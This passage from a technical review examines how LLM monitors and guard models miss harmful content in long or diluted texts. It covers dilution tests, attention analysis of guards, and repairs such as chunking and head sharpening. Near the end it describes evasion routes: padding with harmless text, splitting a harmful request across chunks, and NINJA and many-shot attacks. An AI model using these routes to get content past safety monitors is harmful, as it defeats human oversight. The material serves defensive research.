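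In the dilution test, researchers gave a model a numbered list of 20 to 200 sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They fixed the number of harmful sentences between 10 and 100, then added harmless ones. Ten harmful sentences could make up half of a 20-sentence list or 5% of a 200-sentence list. The researchers ran each setting with 128 random selections of sentences.

When the models judged each sentence separately, recall ranged from 70.5% to 98.4%, depending on the model and dataset. In the lists, recall fell for all three models as the researchers added harmless sentences.

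Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful, also fell. This is weaker evidence of dilution, because precision normally falls when harmful sentences become rarer, even if the model judges each sentence as before.

The models often flagged about the right proportion of sentences but chose some of the wrong ones. This could mislead an operator who checks only the total number of flags. If ten of 200 sentences are harmful and a model flags ten, the total is correct even if only four of the flagged sentences are harmful.

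Models in the study have to find every harmful sentence, which is harder than what most monitors have to do, since a monitor that blocks whole texts needs to find only one. If a model had a 50% chance of finding each of ten harmful sentences, independently of the others, it would find at least one 99.9% of the time. The results are therefore more relevant to checking a single short passage, or to moderation that has to remove every abusive comment, than to blocking a text with many harmful sentences.

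Position had a different effect here than in SafetyNIAH. In lists of about 1,500 tokens, the models generally found harmful sentences best at the beginning and worst at the end, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets. The task, models and lengths all differ between the studies, so an operator can't assume which position will be weakest for its own monitor.

### Detecting harm during another task

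Researchers seem to have measured the effect of a competing task much less directly. A good test would show whether a monitor flags a hazardous passage less often because the model is also translating, debugging or answering questions. The closest studies instead measure whether a model refuses or mentions the hazard.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, each paired in turn with nine ordinary tasks. An automatic classifier then judged whether the answers were harmful.

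| Task | Average share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Translate the text | 51.2% |
| Summarise it | 40.0% |
| Explain it | 35.2% |
| Improve its style | 31.9% |
| Write posts on the same topic | 7.1% |

These differences don't show that the models noticed harm less often while translating. A faithful translation of a harmful text is usually harmful too, but a new post on the same topic may contain none of the original material.

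In a more informative experiment, Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, with and without an instruction to check the text for safety first. With the check, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' shares were below 5%. The models could evidently recognise most of the texts as harmful.

This doesn't prove that translation prevented the models from noticing the harm. A model may recognise hateful text and translate it anyway, because a content moderator or a historian could have a good reason to ask. The instruction to check may have changed how the models responded to the harm rather than whether they detected it.

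The same study found that dilution also affects models doing a task. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, reducing the harmful share from 100% to 10% increased the share of harmful translations by 29 to 49 percentage points in four of the six models. The total length stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. Chu and colleagues found that harmless surrounding text also weakened several external filters, though to very different degrees.

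Shin's radiology study comes closer to a paired test because it compares reports of the same finding under a narrow task and an open instruction. For each case, the gap is

gap = *R*(open) − *R*(task)

where *R* is 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. Shin averages the gap over the cases that the model reports under the open instruction, so a finding that the model can't recognise doesn't count as a loss.

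This selection can exaggerate the effect if a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model reports each finding half the time, whatever its instructions. Keeping only the cases it reported under the open instruction would give an average gap of 50 percentage points, even though the task had no effect. This matters little for the radiology texts, because the models reported nearly every finding when asked openly. With less obvious hazards, a researcher should keep all the cases or select cases using a separate run.

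In another test, Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked four models either to count the ribs or to describe everything unusual. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and two Claude models mentioned it in 50% and 54% of cases. When asked to describe everything unusual, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases.

To check for false alarms, Shin ran the models on images with nothing added. None of them reported an artificial object while counting ribs, but GPT-4o did so in 36% of cases under the open instruction. Some of its apparent advantage under that instruction therefore came from a greater tendency to report something, which would not have shown up in a test without harmless cases.

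Shin also checked whether the models completed their assigned task. In a repeat of the radiology test, they produced the requested work-up of the nodule in 91% of cases. This rules out a failure to process the case as the reason they omitted the dangerous finding. The study doesn't show how well a model would handle two explicit duties.

### A proposed paired test

The following design is a proposal, not an established benchmark. It would give a model the same passages under four instructions, always placed before the text:

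| Condition | Instruction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Flag hazardous content | The baseline |
| Monitoring with an easy task | Flag hazardous content and identify the text's language | The effect of adding any second duty |
| Monitoring with a hard task | Flag hazardous content and solve a difficult problem about the text | The effect of a demanding task |
| Task only | Solve the same difficult problem | Whether the model gives an unprompted warning |

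The model should write its flag in a separate field of the answer. Otherwise, a narrow task might suppress the flag just by making the answer shorter. The researcher should also score the main task, because a model could appear to resist distraction by neglecting that task.

Some research on related problems supports varying the difficulty. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) suggests that models near the limit of their ability on multi-image problems may devote too little capacity to safety. This hypothesis is based on correlations, and the proposed test could check whether it holds for harmful text.

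The test should also vary the surrounding text separately from the task. CogLoadBench, a benchmark described in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), is a useful example, although it doesn't test harm detection. It treats the amount of irrelevant material, its similarity to the target and interference from a second task as separate factors. The paper cites a study in which related speech disrupted people's recall more than unrelated speech. In SafetyNIAH, however, related text made harmful passages slightly easier to detect, so researchers shouldn't assume that similarity always lowers detection.

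With 200 harmful passages, the test could detect a moderate effect. If the hard task made the model miss 40 passages it had flagged before and catch six it had missed, recall would fall by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The researcher would also need 200 harmless passages on the same subjects to check whether the model had just become less likely to flag any passage, harmful or not.

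A researcher could also compare a probe's scores on the harmful passage across the four conditions. If the model stops reporting the hazard but the probe's scores stay the same, the operator can rely on the probe. If the probe's scores fall too, the operator has a reason to add a separate detector that never receives the competing task.

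## Finding why a guard model misses content in long text, and repairing it

A guard model may miss a harmful passage in a long text because it doesn't detect the passage, or because it detects the passage but the rest of the text outweighs it. Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guards from their benchmark to see which happens, then tested two repairs that require no retraining.

### From attention to the verdict

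A guard computes the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at the last token of its input. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful passage's share of this token's attention, averaged over all heads and layers, fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. That share went to the harmless text, while the share for the guard's own template fell slightly in most guards. The passage's share would have fallen far more if every token had received equal weight, since the text grew 128-fold. The passage therefore still received disproportionate attention, but not enough to prevent misses.

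The next step was the margin between the two scores:

margin = *z*(unsafe) − *z*(safe)

A guard outputs "unsafe" when the margin is positive. On harmful texts, the average margin shrank in all six guards as the text grew. In several guards, many margins fell below zero, which changed the verdict to "safe". When copies of the harmful passage replaced the harmless text, the margins did not generally fall.

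### Correlations and interventions

The researchers had 48 sets of averages, one for each guard at each of eight lengths. After they controlled for length, attention to the passage correlated at 0.65 with the margin and 0.56 with recall. The margin correlated at 0.83 with recall.

The last figure is unsurprising, because a guard flags a text when its margin is positive. The other two are weaker evidence than 48 independent data points would be, since they come from only six guards. Controlling for length also doesn't remove differences between guards. A better-trained guard might attend more to the passage and have higher recall without one causing the other.

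Interventions give better evidence. On texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, Chen and colleagues hid everything from the guard models except the harmful passage and the template, and average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of harmless text visible instead of the harmful passage, the guards flagged 24.0% of the texts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that preserving the evidence, rather than shortening the input, is what helped. Their control is a weak test of this because it removed the only harmful passage. A stricter control would keep the passage and vary the amount of harmless text. The 24.0% also suggests that some of the original flags weren't caused by the passage. The guards still missed about 30% of the passages when shown them on their own, so dilution can't explain every miss.

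The 47.8% baseline is higher than the same guards' average recall on the main benchmark, which was 39.8% at 16,384 words and 28.8% at 32,768. The researchers may have taken the verdict from the margin here, which would avoid unreadable answers.

A second intervention multiplied the attention that selected heads gave to the passage, then rescaled each head's weights to sum to one. If a head gave the passage 2% of its weight, multiplying by eight would raise this to 14% after rescaling. Factors of two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

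The steady increase is good evidence that the selected heads affect the verdict. The random heads are a weaker comparison than they seem, because a head that gives the passage almost no weight still gives it very little when that weight is multiplied by eight. Strengthening the selected heads recovered much less than hiding the harmless text did, so those heads probably account for only part of the loss.

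### Heads that find harmful passages

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) had already identified a small number of "retrieval heads" in general language models that help copy information from a long text into the answer. Disabling the strongest ones made a model much worse at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, while disabling random other heads did not.

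*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual way to identify retrieval heads, which is to score each attention head by how much it helps to copy a sentence hidden in the text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this method can miss heads that find relevant text by its meaning. The method also suits guard models poorly, because a guard that writes "unsafe" doesn't copy anything from the passage.

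Chen and colleagues instead compared each head's attention per token:

σ = (weight on passage / tokens in passage) / (weight on harmless text / tokens in harmless text)

Suppose a head gives 4% of its weight to a harmful 20-token passage and 80% to 10,000 harmless tokens. Then σ = 0.002 / 0.00008 = 25, so the average harmful token gets 25 times the weight of the average harmless one, even though the passage gets little of the total.

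The researchers ranked the heads by σ at each length, averaged the ranks, and selected the top 5%. In Llama Guard 3, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, that is about 51 heads. Most of the selected heads were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

Training a model as a guard seems to strengthen heads it already had. At 32,768 words, the heads ranked similarly in each guard and its base model, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. But the guards' strongest heads put 1.8 to 5.3 times as much weight on the passage as the base models' strongest heads did.

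### Checking the text in pieces

The first repair, chunked detection, brings the harmful share of the text back up:

1. Split the text into pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, without overlap.
2. Run the guard on each piece separately.
3. Flag the whole text if the guard flags any piece.

A 50-word passage makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word text but about 20% of a 256-word piece. The method doesn't require access to the guard's weights, so an operator can use it with a guard that another company hosts.

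As with a maximum token score, harmless text added at the end can't cancel a flag from a completed piece. Text added before the passage has less influence than it does with a probe, because the guard processes each piece separately and the added text can only shift where the pieces are split.

### Sharpening the selected heads

The second repair, attention-head sharpening, lowers the softmax temperature in the selected heads and leaves the others unchanged. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* becomes

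*A*(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of [*q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / (τ·√*d*)]

Here *q*(*i*) and *k*(*j*) are vectors that the head computes for the two tokens, and their product measures how well they match. Each vector has *d* entries, and τ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary attention. Lowering τ below 1 multiplies every difference between scores by 1/τ, so the highest-scoring tokens gain weight. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.7 on the top 1%, 5% or 10% of heads.

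In the simple formula for dilution, 20 harmful tokens with a lead of 5 receive about 3% of the weight in a text of 100,000 tokens. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the lead to 10, which raises their share to about 81%. This works without knowing where the passage is, but the harmful tokens must already score highest. If one harmless token scores a point above them, it gets 2.7 times the weight of each harmful token at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times at 0.5.

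A fixed temperature only delays dilution. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds δ, Veličković and colleagues proved, no token's weight can exceed

e^(δ/τ) / *n*

in a text of *n* tokens.

### Choosing settings by length

Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each guard by F1, which they calculated for harmful texts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

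They call their method context-aware hyperparameter routing. For each repair, they divided the benchmark into 16 groups by length and by whether the guard was checking a prompt or an answer. They used 70% of the harmful and harmless passages to find the setting with the highest F1 in each group, with no repair as one option, and kept the other 30% for testing. A new text then goes through these steps:

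1. The guard checks the whole text. If it answers "unsafe", the system flags the text and stops.
2. Otherwise, the software looks up the setting for that length and type of text.
3. If the table recommends a repair, the guard checks the text again with that setting, and the second verdict is final.

On average across the guards, chunking slightly lowered F1 for 256-word texts. Pieces of 128 words worked best for texts of 512 to 16,384 words, and pieces of 256 words worked best for the longest texts. The best sharpening temperature was 0.5 at every text length.

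This is a little surprising, because longer texts should need a lower temperature. In a task with playing cards, *Attention at Absolute Zero* found that the best fixed temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and the best for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. In the guards, the lowest temperatures may have given too much weight to harmless words that a head had ranked too high. At 256 words, a temperature of 0.1 in the top 10% of heads gave an F1 of 79.0, compared with 82.7 for the unrepaired guards.

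Chunking itself raised scores much more than choosing the setting by length did. Across five tests, the guards' average score was 61.8 without repair, 82.2 with one fixed chunking setting and 83.6 with the full procedure. An operator could therefore start with one piece size and add the table later.

### How much the repairs recovered

The first three numeric columns give F1 on the held-out part of the main benchmark. The last two give the average change across all five tests, using recall for tests that contain only attacks and F1 for the others.

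| Guard | No repair | Chunking | Sharpening | Change, chunking | Change, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
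| Average | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking brought the weakest guards close to the strongest, but PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained little. PolyGuard did slightly better on the main benchmark and one set of attacks, but worse on two tests of long answers, which cancelled out the gains in its average.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because about 58% of the benchmark's texts are harmful and a guard that flagged everything would score 73.3. The average score without repair is below 73.3, and the score with sharpening is only three points above it.

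The false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. The published averages imply that recall rose from a little over half to about 84% with chunking and 71% with sharpening, so both repairs did more than make the guards flag texts indiscriminately. But no service could refuse 29% of harmless requests, so an operator would have to raise the threshold or send flagged texts to a second check. Chen and colleagues don't report how much recall would remain at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

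Some of the gain comes from repairing the answer format. On the many-shot prompts that had made most of YuFeng-XGuard's answers unreadable, its recall rose from 10.6% to 100% with chunking, but only to 31.6% with sharpening. On the two tests of long answers, sharpening lowered the false positive rate from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The procedure never removes a flag, so the drop probably came from repairing unreadable answers, which the researchers had counted as errors.

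Sharpening requires the guards to process fewer tokens than chunking does on long texts. At 32,768 words, the guards processed 2.94 times as many tokens with chunking as in a single check, and 1.76 times as many with sharpening. Both repairs need a second pass over texts that the first check clears, but chunking also repeats the guard's instructions for every piece. At 256 words, the token counts were almost equal, at 1.44 and 1.48 times that of a single check.

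### False alarms from many pieces

Checking more pieces multiplies false alarms, much as taking a maximum over more tokens does. With 64 pieces, a 1% false positive rate for each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one piece in 99.4% of harmless 512-piece texts. To keep that rate at 1% for 64-piece texts, the guard could wrongly flag only about one piece in 6,400.

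In the benchmark, the six guards flagged 44.3% of harmless 4,096-word texts when they checked them in 64 pieces. This is close to the figure in the worked example only by coincidence, because the guards' errors weren't independent. They flagged 21.8% of shorter harmless texts, which they checked in four pieces of the same size. Independent errors at that rate would have produced false alarms in about 98% of the 64-piece texts.

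Many of the false alarms probably came from the harmless test passages, which the researchers took from safety datasets. Fewer probably came from the filtered Wikipedia text around those passages.

Larger pieces considerably reduce false positives. In texts of 32,768 words, the false positive rate was 75.5% with 64-word pieces and 34.9% with 512-word pieces. The F1 scores were almost the same, at 76.1 and 77.5, so an operator who chose a piece size by F1 could easily overlook the difference in false positives.

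A ServiceNow team reports a similar problem in *AprielGuard* (2025). Llama Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at once, so the team ran it on overlapping chunks and used the highest score. It flagged 71% of harmless records of AI agents' work, which were up to 32,000 tokens long, compared with 17% of harmless texts in public attack benchmarks. Chunking may not be the main cause, since two Granite Guardian models flagged 62% and 90% of the same records, and the paper doesn't mention chunking for them.

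### Harm that no single piece contains

Chunking can also lose evidence by cutting a passage in two. A 50-word passage at a random position has about a 19% chance of crossing a boundary between 256-word pieces, and a 77% chance with 64-word pieces. The guard may still recognise one of the parts, but each part contains less evidence than the whole passage.

Overlapping pieces solve this for short passages. If a new 256-word piece starts every 128 words, at least one piece contains the whole of any passage up to 128 words long. This roughly doubles the computation, because a text that would have made 64 pieces now makes 127. If the guard model had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each piece, the false positive rate for the whole text would rise from 47% to 72%, although neighbouring pieces share text, so the model would often make the same mistake on both.

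Overlapping the pieces doesn't help when the evidence is far apart. A text might name a poison on one page and ask about "the dose" ten pages later, and no 256-word piece would contain both. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) reports that attackers can evade guards by spreading a harmful request across pieces, even when the pieces overlap.

Checking the whole text at once can connect distant evidence, and Chen and colleagues' procedure already starts this way. This check is least reliable on very long texts, where dilution is strongest. Adding it improved the average score across the five tests by only 0.1 points once the table accounted for length and text type. That may understate its value for scattered harm, because the main benchmark puts each harmful passage in one place. An operator could also check larger pieces of several thousand words, which would connect evidence within a few pages but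 require another pass.

*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) uses a parser to work out how the segments of a long answer relate to each other, then uses these relations to combine the guard's scores for the segments. Zhang and Wan report better detection and significantly fewer false positives with a range of guards. Because the method relies on segment scores, it could still miss harm that doesn't affect any segment's score.

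### Training on long text

An operator who can retrain the guard can also train it on long texts. ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 282 long documents and conversations, some with harmful content inserted at various points. It caught 96% of the unsafe texts with a false positive rate of 1%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught only 78%.

These results are much better than those of the repaired guards, but they come from the company's own small test. It had roughly 140 harmless texts, so a 1% false alarm rate is only one or two false alarms. The team also didn't test a version trained only on short texts, so it's unknown how much the long examples contributed. Long training examples greatly improved one of the Gemini probes, which is some reason to think they helped here too.

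### Realistic texts and adaptive attackers

The main benchmark is close to a best case for chunking because its harmful passages are short and self-contained, so a single piece often contains all the evidence. Two of the other four tests also used Wikipedia as padding. The repairs still helped when the surrounding text was different. In real chatbot conversations, chunking raised average F1 from 47.0 to 71.0, and sharpening raised it to 59.0.

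The remaining two tests used published attacks and included no harmless prompts. With chunking, all six guards caught all 320 many-shot prompts. Those prompts contain many harmful sample dialogues, so a guard has many chances to find one. On the NINJA attacks, which hide a harmful instruction in long harmless text, average recall rose from 65.0% to 81.3% with chunking and to 75.2% with sharpening.

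Neither set of attacks was designed to defeat these repairs. An attacker who knew about chunking could scatter the evidence across chunks, and one who knew about sharpening could look for harmless words that draw the selected heads away from the passage. Before relying on either repair, an operator should tell red-teamers exactly how the repaired guard works and have them attack it.
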